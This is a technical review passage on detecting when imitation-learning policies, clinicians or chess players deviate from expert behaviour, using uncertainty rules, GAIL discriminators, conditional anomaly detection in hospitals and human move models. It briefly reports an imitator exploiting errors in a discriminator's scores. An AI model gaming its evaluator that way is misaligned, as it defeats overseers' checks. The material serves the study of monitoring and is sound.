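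In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) gave their predictor the proposed action as well as the situation. It learns to output −1 for the expert's action and +1 for the novice's action when the two are far apart. Training also passes high scores back to earlier steps, so the alarm can come before the mistake. In one driving example, the car in front turned suddenly and a human supervisor saw the need to step in, but the ensemble's variance stayed below its threshold. Later in training, the variance triggered a request for help on a curve that the novice could already handle.

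When limited to 2,000 expert steps, the new method produced a novice that succeeded in 82 percent of test drives, compared with 60 percent for the ensemble method. The expert was again a program, so the result doesn't show how well the predictor would work with inconsistent human drivers. Cai and colleagues kept the discrepancy rule for deciding when the expert should hand control back, because the expert is already acting at that point and the comparison requires no extra expert input.

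### Experts who vary

Both original rules have trouble with human experts, who may act differently in the same situation. Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* that this makes the discrepancy between novice and expert a noisy signal. They also note that it is awkward for a player to keep steering a car that mostly doesn't respond. Their rule uses only the novelty of the state. One network with fixed random weights turns each state into a set of numbers, and another learns to reproduce those numbers on the training data. A large error means the state is unfamiliar.

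In a racing game, this rule handed control to the expert 368 times during training, compared with 2,785 times for the ensemble method, and the resulting novices finished laps about equally often. The advantage over discrepancy was less clear on HalfCheetah, where a discrepancy-based method needed 312 handovers and the novelty rule needed 708, although the novelty rule's novice ran somewhat better. The researchers attribute this to the expert being a program that acted consistently.

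Measuring doubt by the disagreement within an ensemble can also mislead when experts vary. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) shows this with a task in which the demonstrations go round a circle in either direction. Where the paths divide, the networks in an ensemble disagree even though the place is familiar. *Diff-DAgger* instead uses a single diffusion policy, a network that generates actions by gradually removing noise. To score a proposed action, the method adds noise to it and measures how badly the network predicts that noise. A high error for several steps in a row triggers a request for help.

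Across three simulated robot tasks, this raised the F1 score for predicting failure, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, by an average of 42.7 percent over the ensemble method. Either direction around the circle scores as normal, but the method's score still comes from the imitator's own policy, so a thoroughly learned mistake could also score as normal.

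### Using both rules to time the handover

Some recent methods use neither doubt nor discrepancy. *TubeDAgger* (2025) decides when to call the expert based on which states the system can reach, and *Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses a model that scores progress on the task. Others keep a version of both checks. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) compares a two-armed robot's camera images with those in stored demonstrations, and its planned movements with what the demonstrators did at the most similar moments. The robot keeps control only if both match well enough.

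They tested this on a box-opening task, with the box moved five centimetres. With both checks, control passed to the human operator every time it should have. Without the threshold on visual similarity, control never passed to the operator, probably because the robot was repeating the grasp that had worked for the old position, so its movements still resembled the stored ones. Without the action check, the system caught 90 percent of the failures, but only 56 percent of its attempts to give control back to the robot came at a valid moment. Each figure comes from only ten runs on one task, but the results suggest that comparing actions is most useful after the scene looks familiar again, when the robot may still be planning the wrong movement.

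The two signals can also arrive at different times. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TimelyDAgger* that novelty may appear before the robot needs help, while inconsistent actions may appear only after it has made a mistake. Their alarm monitors internal features that lie between the robot's vision and its choice of action, and they use discrepancy afterwards to adjust the alarm's threshold. If the expert takes over and does what the robot would have done anyway, the threshold rises so that the next alarm comes later. If the expert first has to undo the robot's last movement, the threshold falls. In a simulated drawer task, with the same number of expert actions for training, the robot succeeded 42 percent of the time when the expert took over immediately and 78 percent when the expert waited until step 80.

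## Discriminators trained to tell imitator from demonstrator

When the expert is no longer available to consult, an output check can judge actions using a discriminator, a classifier trained on recordings of both the demonstrator and the imitator to tell which of them acted. One well-known imitation learning method produces a discriminator as a by-product.

### Adversarial imitation step by step

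*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) adapted the generative adversarial network (GAN), a method from image generation. In a GAN, a generator network produces artificial images, and a discriminator network learns to tell them from real ones. The generator improves by producing images that the discriminator classifies as real. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the policy replaces the generator, and pairs of a situation and an action replace the images.

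Training begins with a set of demonstrations and an untrained policy, and then repeats three steps:

1. The policy acts in the environment, usually a simulator, while software records each pair (s, a).
2. An update to the discriminator D moves D(s, a) towards 1 on the demonstrator's pairs and towards 0 on the imitator's.
3. A reinforcement learning update changes the policy, with the discriminator's score as the reward, so that behaviour resembling the demonstrator's becomes more probable. Each update changes the policy only slightly, because the estimates behind it are noisy.

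The discriminator's output, D, is high for the demonstrator here, as in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018). Ho and Ermon use the opposite convention.

Unlike cloning, GAIL evaluates the imitator in the situations the imitator itself reaches. If the policy drifts towards the kerb, the discriminator scores the resulting pairs low, and the policy learns to avoid the drift. But the imitator has to practise to learn this way. Ho and Ermon's imitators needed about as much practice as their experts, which were programs, had needed to learn the tasks by reinforcement learning.

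They tested the method on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, in which a humanoid body had to learn to move, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while cloning never got past 60 percent of the expert's performance. On a simpler task called Reacher, cloning needed fewer demonstrations. Results with programs as experts may not carry over to people. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents and found that the best design choices differed between human and artificial demonstrations.

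Ho and Ermon used the discriminator only to train the policy. An operator could also keep it to score each action of the finished imitator and raise an alarm when the score is low. Other fields already use discriminators this way. The survey *Deep Learning Advancements in Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes detectors that pass new data straight to a GAN's discriminator and flag whatever it rates as probably fake. *Deep Learning in Deterministic Computational Mechanics* (2023) describes a discriminator that checks whether a fast approximate model of a physical system is still valid for a new input. *A Multi-perspective Approach To Anomaly Detection For Self-aware Embodied Agents* (2018) is closer to robotics, with discriminators that score camera frames together with the apparent motion in them to find unusual objects or movements. But none of these discriminators compares a demonstrator's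 actions with an imitator's, and that comparison makes the score harder to interpret.

### What the score measures

Let p_E(s, a) be the share of the demonstrator's time spent on a particular pair, and p_π(s, a) the imitator's share. If the discriminator trains on equally many examples from each, a single pair contributes

p_E log D + p_π log(1 − D)

to the quantity that training maximises. At the maximum the derivative is zero, so p_E/D = p_π/(1 − D), which gives

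D = p_E / (p_E + p_π).

An ideal discriminator's score is therefore the probability that the pair came from the demonstrator, if both sources were equally likely to begin with. Suppose a situation is equally common for both. If the demonstrator takes some action there with probability 0.30 and the imitator with probability 0.10, then D = 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. If the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.06, D = 0.25.

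The chain rule splits this score as it splits surprise. In terms of odds,

D/(1 − D) = [p_E(s)/p_π(s)] × [p_E(a|s)/p_π(a|s)].

The state ratio, in the left bracket, compares how often the imitator and the demonstrator reach the situation. The action ratio, in the right bracket, compares how often they choose the action once there. An ordinary discriminator multiplies the two ratios, so it mixes an input check with an output check.

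| Case | State ratio | Action ratio | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared situation; action three times as common among people | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Shared situation; action three times as common for the imitator | 1 | 1/3 | 0.25 |
| Car is near the kerb ten times as often as people are, and steers back as a person would | 1/10 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Car reaches a junction a quarter as often as people do, and brakes there four times as readily | 4 | 1/4 | 0.50 |

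Near the kerb, the discriminator gives its lowest score to a correction that a human would make. At the junction, the effects of excessive braking and rare visits on the score cancel out, so the score looks unremarkable.

In practice, most of the useful training signal may come from the state ratio. Orsini and colleagues found that discriminators that weren't given the actions trained imitators almost as well as those that were. In a door-opening task with human demonstrations, leaving out the actions even helped. States show the effects of earlier actions, which is often enough for training, but a monitor may need to judge an action before its effects appear. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) also warns that matching how often the expert visits each state does not, in general, guarantee that an imitator behaves like the expert.

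### Training on matched states

To isolate the action ratio, the discriminator needs the same situations under both labels. An engineer could take each recorded situation, label the demonstrator's action as human, and then ask the imitator what it would do there, without carrying the action out. Every situation then appears equally often on both sides, so the state ratio is 1 and

D = p_E(a|s) / (p_E(a|s) + p_π(a|s)).

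This requires no practice in the environment, but it covers only situations that demonstrators reached. DAgger could supply others.

D compares the human probability of an action with the imitator's, so it differs from action deviation even when the states are matched. Suppose 45 percent of drivers would pass a mattress on the left, and the imitator does so 90 percent of the time. Then D = 0.33, although passing on the left is common among human drivers. An action that one driver in a thousand would take scores 0.5 if the imitator takes it equally rarely. A monitor that flags scores below 0.4 would therefore flag the common manoeuvre and miss the rare one.

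If the imitator's own probability is available, the monitor can undo the comparison:

p_E(a|s) = p_π(a|s) × D/(1 − D).

For the action with an imitator probability of 0.06 and a score of 0.25, this gives 0.06 × 1/3 = 0.02, or an action deviation of 3.9. Together, the policy and the discriminator act as a model of human behaviour, though an error in the discriminator's score causes an error in the estimate.

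### Where the discriminator has nothing to learn from

When the imitator copies the demonstrator perfectly, p_E equals p_π and D is 1/2 for every pair. This is harmless as long as the imitator keeps behaving as it did in training. But suppose a later software fault makes it always take an action that drivers take one time in a thousand. The imitator also took that action one time in a thousand during training, so the old discriminator still scores it at 1/2.

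*Anomaly Detection via Minimum Likelihood Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes a similar decline in GANs used to detect anomalies. Early on, the generator's output is nearly random, and the discriminator learns a loose boundary far from the normal data. The boundary tightens as the generator improves, but eventually the discriminator's scores approach 1/2 and detection gets worse. The most useful discriminator may therefore come from partway through training.

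Detectors built on GANs often work, even though a fully trained discriminator should in theory be useless for detection. *GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection* (Han, Chen and Liu, 2020) attributes this to the generator's remaining faults. For example, a generator that still produces images of shirts with uneven sleeves gives the discriminator examples of anomalies. An imitator's remaining mistakes could likewise help a discriminator recognise failures that resemble them.

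If neither the demonstrator nor the imitator has ever produced a pair, the formula gives 0/0. Han and colleagues proved for one variety of GAN that the discriminator's values at such points have no effect on its training objective. The network still produces a number, but the data do not determine it. If neither people nor the imitator drove in snow during training, a snowy road could score 0.9 as easily as 0.1. The state ratio is therefore a poor substitute for an input check, even though it depends on the situation. It picks out situations that the imitator reached more often than people did in training, but may miss those new to both.

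The training samples may also contain none of the imitator's rare mistakes. If the imitator makes an error once in a million decisions, there is about a 90 percent chance that 100,000 samples will include no examples of it. At ten decisions per second, the finished imitator would make that error about once every 28 hours. The discriminator might still catch the error if it resembled more common ones, but an engineer would have to collect ten million samples to expect even ten examples of it.

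### Accurate for the wrong reason

A discriminator can also succeed by using differences that have nothing to do with behaviour. Żołna, Reed and colleagues studied this in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019), using simulated robot arms and 100 human demonstrations for each task. Their discriminators received camera images but no actions. A discriminator can recognise a clumsy imitator by its movements, but as the imitator improves, the discriminator has to rely more on other differences.

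In one task the arm had to lift a red block while two irrelevant blocks lay nearby. Ordinary discriminators reached perfect accuracy by memorising where the blocks had started in all 100 demonstrations. The researchers then collected 25 new human demonstrations, which the discriminator scored below 0.5, while its scores for the training demonstrations approached 1. This is close to a direct measurement of false alarms, and the result is very poor, because a monitor with its threshold at 0.5 would have raised an alarm at people doing the task normally.

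Another experiment showed that even a perfectly accurate discriminator can train imitators poorly. The researchers replaced the discriminator with an oracle that always gave 1 to the demonstrators' frames and 0 to the imitator's. On the plain lifting task, the resulting imitators earned only about half the reward that the researchers' own method achieved. With the extra blocks present, they learned essentially nothing. The oracle's score depended only on who had acted, not on how well, so it gave an imitator no information about which of its movements were better.

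The researchers' remedy, TRAIL, uses the first ten frames of each run, before the arm has done much of the task. If the discriminator can tell the demonstrators' early frames from the imitator's, it must be using irrelevant features. Whenever it classifies at least half of these frames correctly, training reverses its objective on them so that it unlearns the difference. The TRAIL discriminator gave similar scores to the old and new demonstrations. With the extra blocks present, the imitator's best reward in the first 12 hours of training was about 180 out of 200, compared with about 30 for a version without the early-frame rule. Both versions trained on randomly cropped, rotated and recoloured images. The early-frame rule was not enough by itself, since TRAIL's reward on the same task was only about 10 without these distortions.

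Starting the imitator's practice runs from block positions copied from the demonstrations was a simpler change, and it also helped the version without the early-frame rule train a much better imitator. This is a partial form of matching states. If the states matched fully, the background would offer no clue, though a large network could still memorise which action the demonstrator took in each recorded situation and mark down other actions that are just as human. The discriminator would also need to receive actions, because it could not tell imitator from demonstrator by matched states alone.

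### Successful runs labelled as wrong

The labels become misleading as an imitator improves. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied imitators that follow written instructions, such as "go to the yellow key", in a simple grid world. Every run by the imitator is labelled a negative example, which the discriminator is trained to score low, even if the imitator did exactly what the instruction asked. The researchers call these successful runs false negatives, meaning mislabelled training examples rather than failures that a monitor misses.

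To measure the harm, they used the environment's record of which runs succeeded to remove those runs from the negative examples. The table shows how often the resulting imitators succeeded.

| Demonstrations | All runs as negative examples | Successful runs removed |
|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 | 52.3% | 99.5% |
| About 15,600 | 86.6% | 99.5% |
| 125,000 | 98.7% | 99.7% |

These are success rates for imitators, not alarm rates. But removing the mislabelled runs was the only change, so the ordinary discriminator must have been much worse at recognising good behaviour. The researchers' explanation resembles the one for the memorised blocks. If the imitator is perfect, the discriminator can reduce its training error only by fitting accidental details of the demonstrations.

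Removing the successful runs also changes what the discriminator measures. Its negative examples are now failures, so it learns to separate success from failure. They no longer include runs that succeed in a way no person would. This may make the discriminator better at detecting failures but worse at checking whether behaviour is human. The filter also requires a record of which runs succeeded, and an operator who had that record while the imitator was working would have less need of a monitor.

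A second method avoids this requirement by pairing each of the imitator's runs with the wrong instruction. A run that correctly goes to the yellow key becomes a negative example of "go to the red ball". Combined with another discriminator that recognises unfinished runs, this method gave the imitator success rates of at least 96.5 percent on three tasks, even with the smallest sets of demonstrations. The mismatched pairs are contextual anomalies, like hard braking on an empty motorway. An engineer could build an output check the same way, by pairing recorded human actions with situations from other moments in the log.

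The grid-world experiments also show two ways this could go wrong. If the false instruction names an object that is not in the room, the discriminator can detect the mismatch from the opening scene without using the behaviour. Żołna and colleagues also tried training a discriminator only on the demonstrators' runs, with true and false instructions. On the hardest task, with the full set of demonstrations, the imitator trained with this discriminator succeeded only 53.1 percent of the time. They think the imitator exploited errors in the discriminator's scores for runs unlike any demonstration. A monitor trained only on shuffled human data could have the same weakness, since an imitator's mistakes may look nothing like human actions in the wrong situation.

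### Accuracy that changes from epoch to epoch

None of these imitation experiments measured how many of a trained imitator's failures its discriminator would catch. Researchers have tested discriminators as anomaly detectors mainly on images, video and computer network records. *Old is Gold* (Zaheer, Lee and colleagues, 2020) trained a GAN on surveillance video of people walking and tested it on video that also contained bicycles, skateboards and vehicles. The generator cleaned up a noisy copy of each image, and the discriminator scored the result.

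Detection accuracy changed substantially from one epoch (a pass through the training data) to the next. The detector did very well at its best epochs, but later epochs were not reliably better than earlier ones. The only way to find a good epoch is to test the detector on real anomalies, so an operator who has recorded few failures cannot tell whether training stopped at a good one.

To solve this, the researchers added a short second stage of training, in which the discriminator learned to separate good reconstructions from bad ones instead of real images from generated ones. Some of the bad ones came from a copy of the generator saved after the first epoch, when its output was still crude. For others, the researchers averaged two crude images and passed the blend through the finished generator, to simulate how it handles unusual input. The AUROC rose from 92.9 to 98.1 percent and varied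 much less with the choice of epoch. When they gave the discriminator the blended images directly, without passing them through the generator, the AUROC fell to 88.5 percent, lower than before the second stage, which shows that badly chosen artificial anomalies can be worse than none.

Applying the same idea to imitation would mean saving early versions of the imitator and using their actions as negative examples. These versions would make cruder and more frequent mistakes than the finished imitator, and the discriminator's scores would not drift towards 1/2 as the imitator improved.

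Han and colleagues dealt with instability by training three generators and three discriminators together, in randomly chosen pairs, and averaging the anomaly scores. In tests that treated each of ten kinds of photograph in turn as the anomaly, the best detector's average AUROC rose from 0.731 to 0.868, although its AUROC for frogs fell from 0.931 to 0.764. A single discriminator represented new images of normal objects differently from the training images, which suggests that it had overfitted, as the block-lifting discriminators had. The ensemble represented both sets of images similarly. These detectors also used reconstruction error, so the results do not show how well the discriminators' scores would have worked alone.

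### Negative examples at the edge of normal behaviour

Drawing the negative actions from a fixed distribution q instead of from the imitator also keeps the score from settling at 1/2. Suppose a car has 50 possible steering settings and the negative examples use each with probability 0.02. In a given situation, a setting people choose with probability 0.30 scores 0.30/0.32 = 0.94, and one they choose with probability 0.0001 scores 0.005. These scores stay the same however good the imitator becomes. Every setting also appears often among the negative examples, even one the imitator would choose once in a million times. Since q is known, multiplying it by D/(1 − D) gives the human probability, so the discriminator becomes a separate model of human behavior.

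This works less well when an action has many parts. A robot arm with seven joints and 50 settings for each has about 780 billion possible actions, and nearly all of them are far from anything a person would do. A discriminator could easily reject random combinations without learning where human behaviour ends. Negative examples just outside the human range are more informative.

*Fence GAN* (Ngo, Winarto and colleagues, 2019) trained a generator to produce such examples. The generator gets its best result when the discriminator gives its output a fixed intermediate score, such as 0.5, rather than scoring it as real as in an ordinary GAN. This should place the output around the edge of the normal data. An added penalty keeps the generated points from bunching together. The discriminator's training also gives less weight to errors on generated points than on real ones, so that its boundary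 does not cut into the normal data. In a two-dimensional demonstration, the generated points formed a tight ring around the data, whereas an ordinary GAN's boundary did not enclose the data.

On records of computer network connections, Fence GAN reached an F1 score of 0.95, slightly above the 0.94 of an earlier GAN method and well above the 0.80 of a standard detector that does not use a GAN. Photographs were much harder. Ngo and colleagues treated each of ten kinds of object in turn as the anomaly and report an AUROC of at least 0.60, where guessing would give 0.50. When ships were the anomaly, the discriminator gave them an average score of 0.521 and gave aeroplanes, which were part of the normal data, 0.505. Lower scores indicate stranger inputs, so it rated aeroplanes as slightly stranger than ships, probably because the two look alike. The researchers also had to tune the method's settings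 separately for each dataset.

A boundary around pairs of situations and actions would still mix the check for unfamiliar situations with the check for unhuman actions, as an ordinary discriminator does. Checking actions alone would require a generator that keeps each recorded situation fixed and varies only the imitator's action. This would require an estimate of how widely people's actions vary in that one situation, but a log of continuous driving or robot control rarely contains exactly the same situation twice.

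## Hospital orders that are unusual for the patient

Hospital records rarely contain two identical patients, but they contain thousands of similar ones, along with what clinicians ordered for each. A group at the University of Pittsburgh has used such records to look for medical errors. Its software raises an alert when a clinician makes a decision that clinicians would rarely make for a patient in that condition. This is an output check on people rather than on an imitator, and the demonstrators are the clinicians who treated earlier patients.

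*Evidence-based anomaly detection in clinical domains*, a 2007 talk by Hauskrecht, Valko and colleagues, gives the example of an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots. It is a normal treatment for most patients but not for one with a haemorrhagic stroke (bleeding in the brain). The University of Pittsburgh's project page, *Outlier-based clinical monitoring and alerting*, explains that ordinary anomaly detection tends to pick out patients with rare diseases or rare combinations of symptoms rather than unusual treatments. The group therefore uses conditional anomaly detection. Several of its early papers, dating from 2007 to 2011, appeared on a preprint server in 2026.

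### From a patient's record to an alert

Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2013), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, describe the method in most detail. They used the records of 4,486 patients who had heart surgery at a large teaching hospital. The software works in five steps:

1. It divides each record at 8 a.m. every day. Everything up to that time describes the patient's state, s, and the orders of the next 24 hours are the actions, a.
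2. It converts the state into a fixed list of 9,282 features. A platelet count, for example, contributes 28 features, including its latest value, its recent slope and its lowest value so far.
3. For each of 335 laboratory tests and 407 drugs, a separate model learns from earlier patients when clinicians order it. The model is a support vector machine (SVM), which finds a boundary between the states that led to the order and those that did not. The software then estimates a probability from how often past patients at a similar distance from the boundary received the order.
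4. It scores what the clinicians actually did as 1 − p(a|s).
5. It raises an alert if the score passes a threshold.

This score ranks actions in the same order as action deviation, since both rise as p(a|s) falls. An omission also counts as an action. *Conditional Outlier Detection for Clinical Alerting* (Hauskrecht, Valko and colleagues, 2010) describes a patient who has taken the anticoagulant heparin for six days and whose platelet count is low and falling. Heparin can cause a life-threatening condition with these signs. Clinicians would typically order an antibody test to confirm it, so not ordering one is an anomaly.

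The software can score a day's orders only when the day is over, and by then the patient's condition may have changed. It therefore scores each action twice, against the patient's state before and after, and uses the lower score. If leaving out a drug scored 0.95 against the patient's state on Monday morning but only 0.30 against their state on Tuesday, because they had started to bleed, the alert score would be 0.30. This avoids alerts about problems that no longer exist, but an alert can come up to a day after the mistake.

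### Admissions for pneumonia

The group's first evaluation, in 2007, covered only the decision whether to treat a patient with pneumonia in hospital or at home. Hauskrecht and colleagues had data on 2,287 patients from five medical institutions, with 18 yes-or-no facts about each, such as whether the patient was over 50 or had a very fast pulse. For each patient under review, the software found the 40 most similar patients and used their cases to estimate the probability of the decision actually made.

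Three physicians independently reviewed 100 of the cases, using the same facts as the software. The researchers counted a decision as anomalous if at least two physicians disagreed with it or all three were unsure, and 23 decisions met this definition. At one threshold, half of the software's alarms were correct (a precision of 0.5), and it caught about 12 of the 23 anomalous decisions (a recall of 0.53).

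These figures are probably too favourable. The researchers had included 21 of the 100 cases because a simpler detector had flagged them, so the sample probably contained a higher proportion of anomalies than the full dataset. For the full dataset, they estimated a precision of 0.32 at a recall of 0.3, which means about two false alarms for every correct one, with 70 percent of the anomalous decisions missed. They drew the other 79 cases at random from the rest of the data, so they could estimate how many anomalies the check missed, which was not possible in most later studies.

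### Alerts after heart surgery

In a 2008 test, *Conditional anomaly detection methods for patient-management alert systems* compared the approach with a hospital's existing rule for spotting the dangerous reaction to heparin. The researchers created artificial anomalies by reversing recorded decisions about whether to order the antibody test. Of the new detector's alarms, 15.6 percent were correct, compared with 7.2 percent of the rule's. At that threshold, though, the detector caught fewer anomalies than the rule, 84 compared with 136.

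In their 2013 study, Hauskrecht and colleagues tested whether physicians would find the alerts useful. They trained their models on heart-surgery patients from 2002 to 2004 and applied them to patients from 2005 and 2006. They dropped models that predicted clinicians' orders poorly and selected 222 alerts for review. Fifteen physicians reviewed the alerts in groups of three, and an alert counted as useful if at least two of the three said so. The share of useful alerts rose from 25 percent in the lowest band of scores to 66 percent in the highest.

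| Type of alert | Number of alerts | Useful | Useful among alerts scoring 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing laboratory test | 101 | 66% | 73% |
| Drug continued unexpectedly | 66 | 49% | 53% |
| Missing drug | 55 | 40% | 50% |
| All | 222 | 55% | 66% |

Part of the rise in the bottom row comes from the mix of alerts. Missing tests made up 70 of the 99 strongest alerts, and physicians found that type more useful overall. If each type had kept its overall rate, the change in the mix alone would have raised the total from 55 to about 60 percent. The score separated useful alerts from the rest only modestly well, with an AUROC of 0.64. The physicians' answers were also an imperfect standard, since any two physicians in the same group agreed on between 59 and 80 percent of the alerts.

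One useful alert concerned a patient who took levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone. The hospital had ordered a week's supply, the patient stayed longer than planned, and nobody renewed the order. A false alert recommended the blood thinner heparin for a patient two days after surgery, when patients normally receive it. This patient was bleeding persistently and had gone back to surgery, but only the progress notes mentioned this, and the software did not read them. A model of human chess players receives the whole position, but a patient's record may leave out the reason for a decision. Other false alerts arose because clinicians had used a less common alternative treatment. The software used a separate model for each order, so it could report a drug as missing when the patient was already receiving a substitute.

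The researchers chose the 222 alerts from 4,870 candidates, favouring those with high scores. All the candidates were among the most unusual cases for the order concerned. No physician reviewed the orders that raised no alert, so the study does not give a miss rate.

In *Data-driven identification of unusual clinical actions in the ICU*, Hauskrecht, Visweswaran and colleagues repeated the exercise with records of 24,658 intensive-care admissions. Sixteen physicians judged 400 alerts about missing orders. They accepted 52 percent overall, 66 percent of those about laboratory tests and 44 percent of those about drugs. The researchers estimated that the system would raise 0.55 to 0.95 alerts per patient per day. A unit with 20 patients would therefore get 11 to 19 alerts a day, about half of them useful.

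### Prescriptions in working hospitals

A commercial system, MedAware, applies a similar method to prescriptions. It flags an order if past records show that it is very improbable for patients with the same characteristics. *Better medicine through machine learning* (2018) reports that Gordon Schiff and colleagues reviewed its alerts and found that about three-quarters were valid according to the patients' charts, and that 75 percent of the valid ones were clinically useful. About 56 percent of all the alerts were therefore useful, which is close to the Pittsburgh group's result for heart-surgery patients.

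MedAware has also run in a hospital ward, where doctors could act on its alerts. It raised alerts for 0.4 percent of prescriptions, and doctors changed the prescription after 43 percent of the alerts, according to *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025). *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports that at Sheba Medical Center in Israel the system raised almost 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rule-based software. In a study at two academic medical centres in Boston, the existing software would not have raised 68.2 percent of MedAware's alerts.

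A changed prescription is stronger evidence than a panel's opinion, because the doctor was treating the patient at the time. But MedAware also looks for overlapping drugs and changes in a patient's condition, so the figures do not measure the check for improbable orders alone. In the 2025 evaluation, another machine-learning system, MedGuard, raised alerts for 2.28 percent of 438,596 prescriptions, and doctors accepted 56.55 percent of the alerts. But some of these doctors kept the prescription and added a missing diagnosis to the record, which suggests that the error was in the record rather than the order.

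*Machine learning for medication error detection* (Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 22 studies from 2015 to 2025. Detectors trained without labelled errors often had a precision above 75 percent, but the studies did not systematically measure recall. The evidence from working hospitals is therefore mostly about false alarms, with little about how many errors go unnoticed.

### Patients unlike any in the records

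An ordinary order can look anomalous when the records contain few patients like the one being treated. Suppose clinicians order a test for 70 percent of patients with a rare condition, but the records contain only two such patients. There is a 9 percent chance that neither had the test. In that case, an estimate based only on those two would be zero, and ordering the test for a third patient would look like an extreme anomaly. With 40 past patients, the estimate would usually fall between 56 and 84 percent.

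Including less similar patients makes the estimate more stable but can bias it. In their 2007 paper, Hauskrecht and colleagues point out that a treatment may be routine in a small group of patients and rare outside it. A model dominated by the other patients may flag the treatment because the group is small. They compromised by using the 40 closest matches, giving more weight to facts that help predict the decision. With a simple model that treats the facts as independent of each other once the decision is known, this raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.80. A more complex model that could represent links between the facts did not improve, reaching 0.81 with all the patients and 0.80 with 40, probably because 40 cases were too few to fit it well.

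The measure of similarity matters too. Another 2008 version of *Conditional anomaly detection methods for patient-management alert systems* learned its measure from the data, so that patients who received the same decision tended to be close together. The scores cover only thresholds that would flag at most one normal case in 20. With the closest 40 patients, the learned measure scored 20.2 percent and a standard one scored 15.0 percent, while guessing would score 2.5 percent.

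A search for the 40 closest patients always finds 40, even if none of them is close. The 2007 method therefore did not evaluate a patient whose average distance from the matches differed from the usual distance by more than two standard deviations. In effect, an input check switched off the output check. A monitor for an imitator could raise an input alarm instead.

Valko, Kveton and colleagues (2011), in *Conditional Anomaly Detection with Soft Harmonic Functions*, built the caution into the score itself. They wanted to avoid false alarms about isolated points, which lie far from most past cases, and fringe points, which lie at the edge of their own group. Their method links similar patient states in a network, with a weight w that falls rapidly as the distance between two states grows. The recorded decision y is +1 if clinicians made the order and −1 if they did not. The method then finds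 a value ℓ for each state that minimises

c Σ(ℓᵢ − yᵢ)² + Σ wᵢⱼ(ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ)² + γ Σ ℓᵢ²,

where the middle sum runs over pairs of states. The first term keeps each value near the recorded decision, and the second pulls similar patients' values together. The third pulls every value towards zero, which stands for no opinion. It works as if every patient had a weak link to an extra node whose value is always zero. For an ordinary patient the other links easily outweigh this one, but an isolated patient has little else. The anomaly score is |ℓᵢ − yᵢ|.

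Setting the derivative to zero gives the value for one patient:

ℓᵢ = (c yᵢ + W m) / (c + W + γ).

Here W is the total weight of the patient's links to other patients, and m is the weighted average of those patients' values. The invented example below sets c and γ to 1 and uses a patient who did not receive a drug, so y = −1. The third column shows the score if ℓ were just m.

| Patient | W and m | Score from neighbours' average | Score with all three terms |
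|---|---|---|---|
| Many similar patients, who did not receive the drug | 20, −1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Many similar patients, who did receive it | 20, +1 | 2 | 1.86 |
| No similar patients; the nearest ones received it | 0.01, +1 | 2 | 0.51 |

The neighbours' average gives the last two patients the same score, although the evidence about the isolated patient is almost worthless. The full method gives them different scores. It would also give the isolated patient a score of about 0.5 if clinicians had prescribed the drug, so with a threshold of 1, there would be no alarm whether or not they prescribed it.

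Valko and colleagues first tested the method on three artificial datasets with known true probabilities. It ranked 81, 82 and 63 percent of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 73, 65 and 61 percent for the best competing method on each dataset. On the 222 hospital alerts, it matched the physicians' judgements better than an SVM did across the range of settings they tried. They also tested a conventional anomaly detector, which draws a boundary around the patients who received each decision and flags those outside it. Its AUROC stayed below 0.55, barely better than guessing, so knowing that a patient was unusual for the group barely helped to identify mistaken orders.

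### Mistakes that are common practice

More records give more precise estimates of what clinicians do, but they cannot reveal an error that most clinicians make. Suppose patients with some condition should have a particular test, but clinicians leave it out 90 percent of the time. Leaving it out then scores only 0.1, while correctly ordering it scores 0.9 and may trigger an alert.

The pneumonia study may contain real examples. Among the cases their software missed, Hauskrecht and colleagues found patients whom the panel saw no reason to admit. The software had raised no alarm because clinicians had admitted similar patients before. The clinicians may have shared a habit of admitting people unnecessarily, or they may have had good reasons that were left out of the case summaries, which were all the panel saw.

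Visweswaran, Mezger and colleagues (2010), in *Identifying deviations from usual medical care using a statistical approach*, note that unusual care may also be intended and justified. Hospitals and individual physicians have different habits. Records from several hospitals might expose a mistake peculiar to one of them, but they could also produce alerts about harmless local preferences, and they would not help with a mistake common to all.

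The Pittsburgh researchers therefore propose their method as a complement to alerts based on medical rules. A rule that requires the test would catch its omission no matter how many clinicians left it out, but an expert has to write the rule first. An imitator trained on the same records would probably also learn to leave out the test, and a human model fitted to those records would rate the omission as normal.

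## Chess moves scored by a model of human players

Unlike a hospital's records, the record of a chess game shows exactly what a player faced at each move. Partly for this reason, cheating detection in chess is one of the longest-running uses of a separate human model. Cheaters usually get their moves from an engine, a chess program far stronger than any person. The positions they face are ordinary, so an input check doesn't help. An output check has to test whether a person of the player's strength would choose the same moves.

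The International Chess Federation (FIDE) relies on a method developed by Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo. The large online platforms have not published the details of their systems, as the consultancy Oxera notes in *Computer move?*, so Regan's is the one outsiders can study.

### From engine values to human probabilities

Regan (2024), in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, starts with an engine's value for every legal move, measured in pawns. If the best move has the value u₁ and another move has the value uᵢ, choosing the other move loses δᵢ = u₁ − uᵢ. The model converts these losses into the probabilities that a human player chooses each move:

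pᵢ = p₁ raised to the power exp((δᵢ/s)^c).

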